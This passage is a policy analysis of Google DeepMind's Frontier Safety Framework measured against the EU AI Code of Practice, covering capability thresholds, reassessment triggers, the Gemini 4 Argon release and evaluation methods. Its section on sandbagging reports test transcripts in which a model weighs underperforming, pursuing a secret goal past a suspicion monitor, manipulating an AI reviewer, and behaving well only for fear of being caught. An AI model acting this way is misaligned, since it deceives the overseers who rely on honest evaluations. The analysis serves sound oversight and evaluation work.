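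Without such a line, much depends on who makes the decision. thezvi describes a general trend towards holistic assessment, in which a developer runs many tests and then makes an overall judgment. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely where those in charge only want to appear safe. He finds the three major laboratories' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them is willing to commit to anything. Publishing a definition of severe harm would be a modest commitment that would make it harder for a developer to move the line after seeing a model's results.

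### What Google's models have reached

The condition about unreached tiers applies to a particular model, so it matters which levels Google's models have reached. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers its November 2025 flagship, which passed the alert threshold for cyber but did not reach the CCL. Google confirmed this result in the model card for the successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was stronger at cyber tasks but also passed the alert threshold without reaching the CCL. In February, Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached none of the CCLs then in force.

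By October, Google was describing Gemini 4 Argon as a significant step up in its frontier safety domains, according to the executive summary that thezvi reproduces. The table compares Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had assessed under version 3.0.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Past the alert threshold; CCL not reached | Google cannot rule out that it is approaching the CCL |
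| CBRN | Below the alert threshold | Google cannot rule out that it is approaching the CCL, for biological information |
| Harmful manipulation | Below the alert threshold | CCL not among the thresholds named in the summary |
| ML R&D | Below the alert threshold for both CCLs | CCLs not among the thresholds named in the summary |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Below the alert threshold for the older, exploratory CCLs | Google cannot rule out that it is approaching the TCL |

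Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists several Flash models released between these two, including Gemini 3.8 Flash in September. They are unlikely to matter here, since thezvi judges Argon much stronger than 3.8 Flash in essentially every way.

Google DeepMind reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of ML R&D, which suggests that Argon has not reached the acceleration level. Argon presumably cannot replace a whole research team either, since a model that could would have produced such an acceleration. The CBRN TCL is harder to place because Google does not name it in the summary, but a model that may be approaching the severe level has presumably passed the significant one, at least in biology.

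The stealth finding is especially hard to interpret because "cannot rule out" appears both in Google's statement about Argon and in the definition of the level. There is therefore doubt about where the model stands as well as doubt built into the level itself. Google also sets alert thresholds only for CCLs, so "approaching" has no defined meaning for a TCL. thezvi, who reads such reports closely, calls this report's presentation of the thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

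### The missing level above cyber

The FSF has only one cyber level. As long as a model is below it, that level serves as the unreached tier that the Code requires. Once a model reaches it, Google would have mitigations for that level but no published description of a more dangerous model that would require stronger ones. Measure 4.1 does not allow Google to use other criteria instead of tiers for a specified risk.

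Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro clearly met the condition, because Google found that neither had reached the cyber CCL. Argon appears to meet it too, because Google describes it as approaching the CCL, which most naturally means it has not reached it. But Google's wording doesn't specify how close Argon is. Mitigations do not help settle whether Argon meets the condition, because a safeguard that blocks cyberattacks makes a model safer to release without bringing its capabilities back below the CCL.

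The safety margin complicates Argon's case. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, Measure 4.1 requires it to allow for tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do and for capabilities that improve after the assessment. A cautious company would treat a model that may be close to the cyber CCL as having reached it. Google seems to have done something like this, since it says it put mitigations in place in response to Argon's new capabilities. Strictly speaking, the margin applies to the decision and doesn't change the tiers, so the cyber CCL can still count as unreached. But if Google already treats Argon as a model at its top cyber level, it can no longer use that level to decide when to do more.

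CBRN has two levels but the same problem, because the TCL is below the CCL. If Argon or its successor reached the CCL in biology, it would have reached Google's highest CBRN level, whatever it could do in chemistry. Neither adding a TCL for cyber nor counting the alert threshold as a tier would create a level above the CCL.

Harmful manipulation also has only one level, but the problem is less pressing there because Google does not list that CCL among the thresholds Argon may be approaching. The problem is least pressing for loss of control, where a model that reached the stealth TCL would still have two ML R&D CCLs above it, acceleration and then automation. This order is a little artificial, since evading oversight and doing AI research are different skills, but it gives Google an unreached tier for some time.

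The gap should not be hard to fill. The CCL names all end in "level 1", which suggests that Google has left room for more, and it expects the levels to evolve. A second cyber level could follow the pattern of the ML R&D levels, which move from a model that helps researchers work faster to one that can replace a team. It could separate a model that helps attackers from one that can plan and carry out a high-impact attack without them. For CBRN, Google could add a level for uplift to well-resourced groups, whom the present definitions leave out.

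Timing matters more than drafting, because Google must confirm its Code Framework at least two weeks before a release. If Google discovered in final testing that a model had reached the cyber CCL, it would have to define a higher level and outline its mitigations while preparing the release. It would be better to define that level before a model reaches the current one. Google may already have done so in a document that only the AI Office has, but judging by the public record, the condition is only partly covered for cyber and CBRN.

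### Forecasting the next level

Measure 1.1 also requires the company to estimate, separately for each risk that has tiers, when its models will reach a tier they have not yet reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts produced with other providers. The company must justify it and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Measure 3.5 requires the company to use best efforts to gather relevant information by monitoring models after release.

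The FSF contains no such estimates, and the closest public substitute is the reasoning behind Google's alert thresholds. Google DeepMind explained in February that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of testing will reach the corresponding CCL. This is a limited forecast, because it gives the earliest time a model might reach the CCL but not when one probably will. The assumption also stops applying once a model passes the alert threshold, which is when a forecast matters most.

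Google's results would support a rough estimate. In cyber, its models had passed the alert threshold by November 2025, and eleven months later Google still described Argon as possibly approaching the CCL. Progress may have been quicker in CBRN. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold in February 2026, and by October Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the CCL. Two observations for each risk are too few to establish a trend, and Google may have changed its tests or thresholds between them. Still, the results suggest that a forecast for either risk should treat it as a serious possibility that Google's next flagship model will reach the CCL.

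Google has understandable reasons to keep its forecasts private. A date for a dangerous capability reveals something about product plans, and critics would criticise the company if the date proved wrong. The Code allows for both concerns, since the estimates go to the AI Office under confidentiality rules and the recitals recognise that information about future developments is subject to change. Google could also publish a wide range of dates for each domain without naming a model, which would give hospitals, software companies and governments some idea of how long they have to prepare.

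The wording of the levels limits how precise any forecast can be, because nobody can say exactly when "severe scale" harm will become possible without knowing what counts as severe. The ML R&D levels add to the difficulty, because Google DeepMind warns that a model able to automate a research team could help an actor reach capabilities far beyond its other CCLs in a short time. A cyber or CBRN forecast that assumes steady progress therefore depends on a forecast of when AI will begin to speed up its own development. If Google has sent the AI Office timelines for all four risks, that assumption should be among those it has to justify.

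## When a model must be assessed

Google finds out that a model has reached a critical capability level only by testing the model. The Code and the FSF both combine frequent light checks with occasional full assessments, but the triggers for each kind differ.

### The Code's two speeds

Measure 1.2 of the Code requires lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, including during development. These can be automated, and they need not meet the Code's standards for rigorous testing. The signatory runs them at "trigger points" it chooses. The Code lets it define these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it answers) or affordances such as tools. Under Measure 1.1, the Code Framework must describe and justify the trigger points. For example, a company could test after every doubling of training compute, but it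 would have to explain why nothing dangerous is likely to emerge between doublings.

A signatory must complete the full assessment, from identifying risks to mitigating them, at least once before placing the model on the market. It must repeat the assessment whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined", and about every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

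Measure 7.6 gives examples of grounds for reassessing a model. The model may have changed through further training, new tools or more inference compute. People may be using it differently, or it may have been involved in a serious incident or a near miss. New research may have shown that the original tests were inaccurate. The signatory must also list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the model's systemic risks would fail, and reassess the model if any of them occurs.

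A worrying result from a light evaluation, monitoring or an incident should lead to a deeper or full assessment. To keep the burden reasonable, the Code lets signatories reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. But when a company deliberately changes a model and plans to release the change, it must finish the new full assessment before the release.

### Google's sequence

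Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for critical capabilities before the model's first external deployment. It counts checkpoints and versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so most later updates are new versions of a model it has already assessed.

For those versions, Google uses a quicker check called a material capability change assessment. It conducts these assessments on various checkpoints at the end of a post-training run, the stage in which a developer refines a model after its main training. Each assessment compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment on origin, size, the kinds of data they handle and general benchmark scores. This is a good choice of comparison, because if Google compared each version only with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to a large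 one without triggering a new full assessment.

A version needs a new full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes this increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks. To decide whether it could, Google may run light versions of its early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the relevant levels.

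The Google DeepMind report on Gemini 3 Pro gives an example of this check. Google ran its full set of CBRN evaluations on an earlier version of the model, and outside groups also tested an earlier version. Google then checked the final version, found no material change in capability and relied on the earlier results. As a precaution, it ran some further CBRN tests on the final version, and the results gave it no reason to repeat the full set. The Code would probably allow this, because it doesn't require signatories to duplicate work that still applies.

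### Alert thresholds and response plans

Without alert thresholds, a model could reach a CCL unnoticed between two full assessments. Google can base a threshold on evaluation results, expert judgement and other evidence, but the FSF does not publish the thresholds or specify the size of the buffer before the CCL.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google may bring in outside experts to help analyse the risk. The response plan that follows usually centres on mitigations, but if Google finds that the risks are still acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, it may move the threshold instead. It can also adjust a threshold or test more often when rapid progress has made the buffer too small.

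Gemini 3 Pro passed the cyber alert threshold but not the critical capability level (CCL). On hard challenges at the level of an experienced security professional, it solved 11 of the 12 older ones but completed none of the 13 newer ones from end to end. Google kept its cyber mitigations in place as a precaution.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to cross this threshold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed it later. An alert that every new flagship sets off gives little information about how much closer the latest one is. The older challenges had also become nearly useless as a test, since a model that solves 11 of 12 has almost no room to improve. Google can therefore have good reasons to move a threshold. The risk is that it moves one because a model has crossed it, and the FSF requires neither an outside review nor a public explanation when that happens.

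The CBRN results show how much the assessment method can matter. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built to reason for longer, crossed the CBRN alert threshold in 2025. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the CCL, but determined after further analysis that it had not. Google then revised the FSF and its assessment method, which now measures expected real-world harm more directly and gives less weight to capability in isolation. Under the revised method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold.

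Gemini 3 Pro was probably no weaker in biology than Deep Think. It did notably better on questions about DNA cloning and about the same on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Google most likely got a different result because it changed what it was measuring. That could well be an improvement, because multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to whether a novice could make a weapon, and experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it gave them little beyond what was on the web. Google also kept its CBRN mitigations. Still, a model can go from above an alert threshold to below it without becoming less capable, so outsiders can't read the alerts as a consistent record of progress.

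The Code has no alert thresholds, but Google's partly serve the same purpose as the Code's rule that light evaluations should lead to deeper ones. They also give Google time to prepare mitigations before a risk becomes unacceptable. If the thresholds are part of Google's Framework under the Code, any change to them should appear, with reasons, in the changelog that the Code requires. That would address much of the concern about Google moving the thresholds, although the AI Office might be the only reader of the explanation.

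### Triggers before post-training

The FSF names only one regular trigger for the light checks, the end of a post-training run. Google says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", but it gives no other points at which it will test. The Gemini 3 Pro report adds the end of a pre-training run, the long first stage of training, as another example of when Google may evaluate a model. Neither document has a trigger during pre-training.

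In version 1.0 of the FSF, Google aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.1 has no such intervals. Google may have had good reasons to drop them, since compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do, but a stated interval is the kind of trigger point the Code describes.

Waiting until training is almost over to assess a model can be risky, because thieves can steal an unfinished model and Google's own staff can use it. Internal use matters most for ML R&D, where a model might speed up AI research for months before any customer sees it. Google requires an acceptable residual risk before high-risk internal deployment of a model that has reached an ML R&D CCL or the stealth TCL. However, the full assessment that would show whether the model has reached one of these levels is due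 only before external deployment. In the meantime, Google can look at its own research progress, which should help with the ML R&D levels but would reveal little about stealth.

The Code doesn't fully solve this problem either, since its full assessment is also tied to placing the model on the market. But its light evaluations must start during development, and a company could reasonably make wider employee access one of the trigger points for them. The finding for trigger points is "partly covered" because Google names one but does not justify it.

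### When an old assessment no longer holds

Google's condition about undermining the justification is close to the Code's test in Measure 7.6, but stricter in one respect. Google's condition is met if an increase in capability *could* undermine the justification, while the Code's test requires reasonable grounds to believe that something already has. The main difference is that the FSF requires a new assessment only when capability has increased, while the Code requires one when anything materially undermines the justification.

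The table sets the Code's grounds against the FSF.

| Ground for a new assessment under the Code | What the FSF provides | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that the company listed in advance comes true | No such list | Not visible |
| Further training changes the model | A change assessment after post-training, but only a rise in capability counts | Partly covered |
| The model gets new tools or more inference compute | A new assessment only if Google treats the result as a new version with materially greater capability | Partly covered |
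| People use the model differently or build it into new systems | The scope of deployment can affect the residual risk assessment but does not trigger a new full one | Not visible |
| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | Google may update residual risk assessments, safety cases and mitigations after incidents | Partly covered |
| New evidence or methods show that earlier tests were inaccurate | Google may test more often or adjust alert thresholds if progress is too fast for its buffer | Partly covered |

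Suppose Google assesses a model that can search the web, and six months later lets it run code unattended for hours on customers' computers. The weights are the same, and there has been no post-training run to prompt a new assessment. Under the Code, Google would have to ask whether its old justification still holds, because both the model's tools and its use have changed. Under the FSF, it would have to ask only if it regarded the same weights with new tools as a new version.

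Google's full assessments are meant to allow for the systems that people are likely to build with the model. If the first assessment already covered a model that could run code for hours, it still holds when that feature is added later. This works as long as Google predicts later uses correctly, but new products are hard to predict six months ahead. A trigger for reassessment based on use would catch the uses Google did not foresee.

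Google's practice may also be better than the text. It tested Deep Think separately against the CCLs, even though the model belonged to the existing Gemini 2.5 family, and the tests triggered the CBRN alert. Longer reasoning was one of the main differences between Deep Think and the rest of the family, which suggests that Google takes inference compute seriously as a source of risk. But Deep Think also had further training, so the case doesn't show what Google would do if it changed only the inference compute.

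A change in a model's propensities is harder to catch under the FSF. An update could make a model more willing to deceive its users without changing its abilities. General benchmarks would not show this, and even if Google noticed, the capability condition would not be met. The gap is smaller for models at the stealth TCL, because Google periodically reassesses their misalignment risk and may consider their propensities.

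### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the Code has its own rule to spare companies repeated work. A signatory can treat a model as similarly safe or safer if it adds no material risk compared with a "safe reference model". The reference model must normally have completed a full assessment with acceptable results, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication can also be used as a reference. In either case, there must be no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

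The signatory makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, and the new model must pass on three points:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in their tools, propensities or safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially.

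Where the evidence is uncertain, the signatory must leave a wide enough safety margin.

This resembles Google's change assessment, since both compare a model with a fully tested one and rely on quick benchmarks. But doubtful cases lead to more testing under the Code, because its full duties apply unless the company can show that the model meets every condition. Under the FSF, Google has to repeat the full assessment only if it finds both a rise in capability and a possible effect on the justification.

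The two tests also lead to different exemptions. A version that passes Google's check needs no new critical capability assessment. Similarly safe status under the Code mainly exempts a company from particular duties, such as bringing in independent external evaluators, but a new model must still be assessed before it goes on the market. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

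The Code's test and Google's check could give different answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model was stronger than Gemini 3 Pro at cyber tasks, so it would fail the Code's benchmark test for cyber offence unless the gain was minor. It might still have counted as similarly safe for another risk. A company that relied only on Google's check could have concluded that the gain was real but did not threaten the justification, and done no further assessment. Google nevertheless compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with every CCL.

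### Restricted releases

Google's rule that a full assessment comes before the first external deployment has one exception. A footnote to the FSF allows Google to skip the assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as a release to a small number of trusted testers. Google's internal governance must first decide that the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL. For a CCL, this also requires a safety case.

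That condition makes the exception more defensible. Google has to assume the worst about the model's capabilities and then ask whether so few people, under such close control, could do serious harm with it. If they could not, the model's actual capabilities matter little for this release. The exception is also practical, because outside testers often need access before an assessment can be complete. Its weak point is the definition of "low-risk". The FSF glossary describes such deployments as small, private and restricted to particular groups or organisations, but you can't tell from any of these features what the recipients can do with the model.

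Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in stages, is a useful test case. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was withholding the model from the public for the time being. The first users were vetted cybersecurity organisations in Google's Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* says the programme limits access to approved teams and forbids them to resell or share it. Google opened the model to paying customers worldwide on 13 October, though Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that users of the free Gemini service still had to wait.

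The first release fits the glossary's description fairly well. However, Mynavi News' *Google、「Gemini 4 Argon」を一般公開* (2026) reports that members of Fairwind can use Argon without its cyber guardrails. If that was also true on 30 September, a small group had the version with the fewest cyber protections, and cyber is the domain where Google could not rule out that the model was approaching a CCL. Careful vetting makes deliberate misuse unlikely, but a criminal who took over one approved account would have had the same access. It would be hard to call the release low-risk just because it was small.

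Google may not have used the exception. *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Google evaluated Argon under the FSF but does not say when. The published safety report is from October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach on the day of the general release. Neither date shows how much of the assessment Google had finished by 30 September.

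### Was Argon on the market in September?

The Code has no exception for releases to trusted testers. It lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety mitigation, but a mitigation doesn't remove the duty to assess. The company must finish the full assessment before it places the model on the market. If the September release placed the model on the market, the assessment was due before that release.

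The Code uses the AI Act's definition of placing on the market. Article 3 of the Act defines it as first making a model available on the EU market. Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act's recitals and the Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models both list access through an API, an interface that lets customers' software call the model, as one example. The definition does not require a minimum number of users or a public release.

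On this reading, a restricted release can count. If Google gave a European security company access to Argon to protect the company's own systems, Google supplied the model for use in the EU as part of its business. That would be true despite the vetting and the ban on resale, and even if access was free.

The best argument on the other side is that the September release was a test. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product law, handing over pre-production units for testing does not count as placing them on the market. Google presented the release partly as a test. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, it planned to use early testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards before expanding access. But the Commission wrote the Blue Guide with physical products in mind, and the line between testing and use is less clear for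 a model. A security team that uses Argon to look for flaws in its own software is using the product, even if it also reports on how well the safeguards work.

The location of the early users could settle the question more simply. The public accounts don't show whether any organisation in the EU had access in September. If every early user was in the United States, the release did not reach the EU market and the Code's deadline had not yet arrived. If even one EU organisation was using Argon for its own defence, the release probably counted as placing on the market. Giving an EU organisation access only to evaluate the model for Google probably would not have counted.

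Google was selling access worldwide by 13 October, so the deadline for the full assessment was 30 September at the earliest and 13 October at the latest. Whichever date is correct, the wider release also changed who could use the model, which is one of the Code's examples of a trigger point for further evaluation.

Assessment before release is "covered" for general releases and "partly covered" for restricted ones, because a deployment that Google considers low-risk could still place a model on the EU market. Google could close this gap by limiting the exception to people who only test a model and completing the full assessment before any outside organisation in the EU uses the model for its own work.

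## How the evaluations and risk estimates are made

Commitment 3 of the Code sets out how to analyse each systemic risk. Google's reports describe its background research, evaluations and risk modelling in some detail. They contain very few estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be, because Google mainly uses the FSF to check whether a model has reached a threshold.

### What the Code requires

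Measure 3.1 concerns "model-independent information", which is evidence about a risk gathered without testing a particular model. A signatory might study past incidents, review the scientific literature, interview experts or survey people AI models could affect. The European Commission's text lets the signatory choose which methods to use.

This information helps shape the model evaluations under Measure 3.2. The evaluations must be at least state of the art, which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Acceptable methods include question sets, practical tasks, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps real people. The signatory must also do open-ended testing, meant to reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

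Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, in which the signatory starts from its own risk scenarios and traces the paths from the model to the harm. Measure 3.4 requires the signatory to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a pair of labels, such as "unlikely" and "high".

Appendix 3 adds that the evaluations in a full assessment must be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Internal validity means that a result is accurate within the test, which requires large enough samples and keeping the test answers out of the training data. External validity means that the result is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results from the same materials.

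The appendix also covers elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the signatory's scenarios and give the model tools equivalent to those it is likely to have in real products. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Testers need relevant expertise, enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable testing period for most risks.

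### Early warning evaluations

On elicitation for its early warning evaluations, Google DeepMind writes that it will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". (Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps.)

Testing realistic systems in this way is close to the Code's rule on expected use, but the rule on misuse actors has no real equivalent in the FSF. Google accepts that outsiders may try harder than its testers, but the words "seek to" and "appropriate" would allow it to stop well short of what a determined attacker could do. Matching attackers would be especially hard for cyber, because Google's threat modelling includes state espionage.

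Two evaluations in Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro report illustrate this approach. The headings of its Argon report suggest a similar one, with threat models, an assessment against the critical capability level and elicitation for both cyber and manipulation.

### The cyber evaluation

Google began its cyber work with more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final objective. One or two experts per case estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. This is a good example of the risk modelling in Measure 3.3 and uses the kind of historical evidence that Measure 3.1 is meant to cover.

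Google then worked with an outside partner to write 50 challenges that test four skills: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Each challenge covers one step of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. A newer set of 13 challenges simulates whole attacks, in which the model must complete several stages in a row. During testing, Gemini 3 Pro could run commands and Python scripts and search the web.

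Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The model solved 11 of the 12 hardest single-step challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google's experts placed it below the critical capability level because it completed none of the whole attacks.

The scoring rule is cautious because a model that succeeds only 2 percent of the time has about a 78 percent chance of at least one success in 75 attempts. Real attackers can often retry too, although a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Google also counted two challenges that the model solved through unintended shortcuts, because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them in the intended way.

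The result for whole attacks is harder to interpret. Google called it preliminary and did not report how far the model got. A model that completed four of five stages every time would score zero, the same as one that completed none, but it would be much more useful to a skilled attacker who could do the remaining stage. Thirteen challenges are also a small sample. If they were randomly selected from such attacks, a model that could solve up to about a fifth of all such attacks could still plausibly score zero.

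Comparisons between models also need care. Google warns that Gemini 3 Pro had longer step limits and better tools than its predecessors. It also writes that newer models got more attempts, but it lists 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. The number of attempts therefore can't explain the newer model's higher score, though the better tools might explain part of it.

### The manipulation study

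For harmful manipulation, Google ran an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a particular position and could use manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google measured how much participants' opinions changed and whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

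Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were more effective than the flashcards on most measures. Google found no statistically significant difference between the two models and concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold.

The study provides better evidence than a test in which one AI model judges another, because it measures what real people believe and do. But flashcards are a weak comparison, since a human persuader, like the model, can adapt to the listener. Signing a petition is also very different from the high-stakes decisions in the CCL. The study might have found no significant difference between the models only because it was too small to detect a modest one.

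A separate automated test measured how often the models tried to manipulate people. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when it was told only to help the user reach a decision. Google saw no evidence that this made the model more persuasive. Google's finding on the CCL relied mainly on the experiment with people, but the tendency to manipulate also matters under the Code.

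### Research speed as evidence

For ML R&D, unlike in other domains, Google DeepMind may use its own progress in speeding up research as evidence alongside tests, because it expects no outside group to try harder than its own researchers. This evidence also compensates for a weakness in the tests.

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google used RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research tasks that take people several hours. It ran five of the seven tasks, leaving out the two that need internet access. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and on most tasks only the best score counted. Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled the scores of the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and performed about the same on the rest. According to Google DeepMind, the overall result was still substantially below the alert threshold.

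Google argues that a model with low scores on this narrow set of tasks is unlikely to speed up AI research much. That is reasonable, but a high score would not prove that a model would speed up research. A model could be excellent at tasks lasting a few hours and still be poor at choosing which experiments to run or managing a long project. As scores rise, Google will learn more from what happens in its own teams, so the review of research automation in the Argon report is a sensible step.

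Research speed also has problems as evidence, because it is a late signal, it has several possible causes, and outsiders have almost no way to check it.

### Testing whether the model knows

Google ran automated checks in every domain for whether Gemini 3 Pro was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. Its staff also read transcripts from the ML R&D and misalignment tests. They found no sandbagging, but in several cases the model had clearly detected that it was in an artificial environment.

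In one test transcript, the model had a secret goal and information that it would be stopped if too many of its outputs looked suspicious. It considered "sandbagging" by finishing only its ordinary tasks, but decided to pursue the secret goal. In another, it raised the possibility that the reviewer checking its work was an AI model it could manipulate. Google also searched outputs from post-training and found at least one case where the model said that a long conversation might be a memory test.

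These checks depend heavily on the model's written reasoning. Using two automated measures, Google found that 99.98 percent of transcripts were comprehensible and 99.85 percent were informative about the model's output. However, a model could write clear, relevant reasoning that leaves out its real motive. Google considers this unlikely because, with minor exceptions, the model's training did not reward it for what it wrote in its reasoning.

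Fine-tuning would provide a more independent check. Training a copy of the model directly on the test tasks would reward the copy for using abilities it might otherwise hide. The Code lists fine-tuning as an elicitation technique, but Google does not mention fine-tuning in its account of how it elicited Gemini 3 Pro's capabilities.

The problem is more serious for Argon because it is more aware of being evaluated, though thezvi finds mixed evidence on how much this affects its results. In one line he quotes, Argon decides against hijacking a compiler because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This reason suggests that the model might choose differently if it thought no researcher would find out. A model that is aware of being tested can therefore look better behaved, as well as less capable, than it is.

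### How the tests measure up to Appendix 3

The table compares the appendix's quality rules with Google's public documents. Findings that depend on the Gemini 3 Pro report apply only to that model.

| Rule | What Google's documents show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Repeated runs, shuffled answer choices, and spot checks for bugs and false failures | Covered for Gemini 3 Pro |
| External validity | Simulated attacks and a study with real people, but a large gap between petitions and severe harm | Partly covered |
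| Reproducibility | Existing benchmarks and many details of the cyber set-up, but no CBRN test questions | Partly covered |
| Elicitation that matches misuse actors | Tools, web search and many attempts in cyber; no commitment to match attackers | Partly covered |
| Guarding against sandbagging | Automated checks in all domains and manual reading in two; no rule in the FSF's section on evaluations | Partly covered |
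| Qualified teams | References to experts, without their qualifications | Not visible |
| Time and resources | No testing period | Not visible |

Google's report also doesn't specify whether its CBRN testers used a version of Gemini 3 Pro without refusal training. If the tested version refused some questions, the refusals could be mistaken for a lack of knowledge, and the results would understate what a person could get from the model after breaking its safeguards.

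Missing detail is common in the industry. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests and found that all of them were weak on examples of test material and details of elicitation conditions. Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this, since published questions could give dangerous hints or end up in training data. A signatory can also show reproducibility by giving its materials securely to the AI Office. But more detail doesn't always make a report more informative. thezvi complains that he often could not work out what the scores in the 217-page Argon report meant.

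The testing period and the testers' qualifications would be easier to disclose. METR's sample framework has separate sections on qualified teams and adequate resources, and Google could add similar sections to the FSF without revealing anything dangerous.

### From threshold to estimate

The FSF lists the likelihood and consequences of misuse among the factors Google DeepMind could consider, but only in the residual risk assessment, which is for models that have reached a threshold. Google DeepMind can therefore release a model that is below every threshold without estimating how likely it is to contribute to harm. The Code requires such an estimate for every systemic risk a signatory identifies, whichever tier the model has reached.

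Google must already make rough estimates for some risks, because its CBRN and cyber CCLs refer to expected harm. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind says it estimated the harm in its CBRN scenarios from published literature, case studies, surveys and expert judgement. It calls these estimates highly uncertain and uses them to decide which scenarios matter most, but does not publish them. For cyber, it estimated how far AI could reduce the cost of an attack.

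Google chose not to model ML R&D risks quantitatively because the scenarios are abstract and have no historical data. These are good reasons not to give a number, but they don't justify leaving out an estimate altogether, because the Code also accepts labels.

A few sentences in the Gemini 3 Pro report come close to what the Code calls for. Google judged that the model's deceptive behaviour in some tests was "very unlikely to cause severe real world harm", which covers both likelihood and severity. Outside testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate" on a four-point scale. This rating resembles one of the Code's examples of a risk score, but it describes what the model could contribute to an attack, not how likely an attack is. The report has no comparable estimate for cyber, manipulation or CBRN as a whole. In the part of Argon's executive summary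 that thezvi reproduces, Google mentions potential for severe harm in biology without saying how likely that harm is.

The next table shows what a minimal estimate for cyber offence might have added for Gemini 3 Pro. The ratings are illustrative and not Google's. They cover the first year after release and assume the model has no safeguards.

| Scenario | Likelihood that the model makes the difference | Severity | Main evidence |
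|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals carry out more small attacks because each takes less work | Likely | Moderate | 11 of 12 hard single-step challenges solved |
| A skilled group carries out a high-impact attack that would otherwise have cost too much | Unlikely | High | Strong on single steps, but no whole attack completed |
| An unskilled attacker relies on the model for an entire high-impact attack | Very unlikely | High | None of the 13 whole attacks completed |

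A finding of "CCL not reached" is compatible with all three rows, but it doesn't show how they differ. The cyber CCL was not designed to catch the most likely harm in the table. More evidence would help most with the middle row, because partial results from the 13 whole attacks could change its rating. If that rating rose from "unlikely" to "possible" for a later model, the AI Office would see the risk rising even if Google still found that the model had not reached the CCL.

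Labels such as "unlikely" would need definitions, because one reader might take the word to mean 1 percent and another 30 percent. Google could reasonably object that even well-defined labels would make guesses look more rigorous than they are. But deciding that a model falls short of "additional expected harm at severe scale" already depends on similar guesses. If Google wrote them down, the AI Office could question the likelihood and the severity separately.

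In September 2025, Google DeepMind said that its assessments included "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". These determinations are decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, while the risk estimates in Measure 3.4 are part of the evidence for those decisions. The finding for Measure 3.4 is "partly covered", because the Gemini 3 Pro report includes occasional estimates but no systematic ones. The AI Office may have more estimates, since the Code requires signatories to include them in the Model Report.

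## Independent external evaluation

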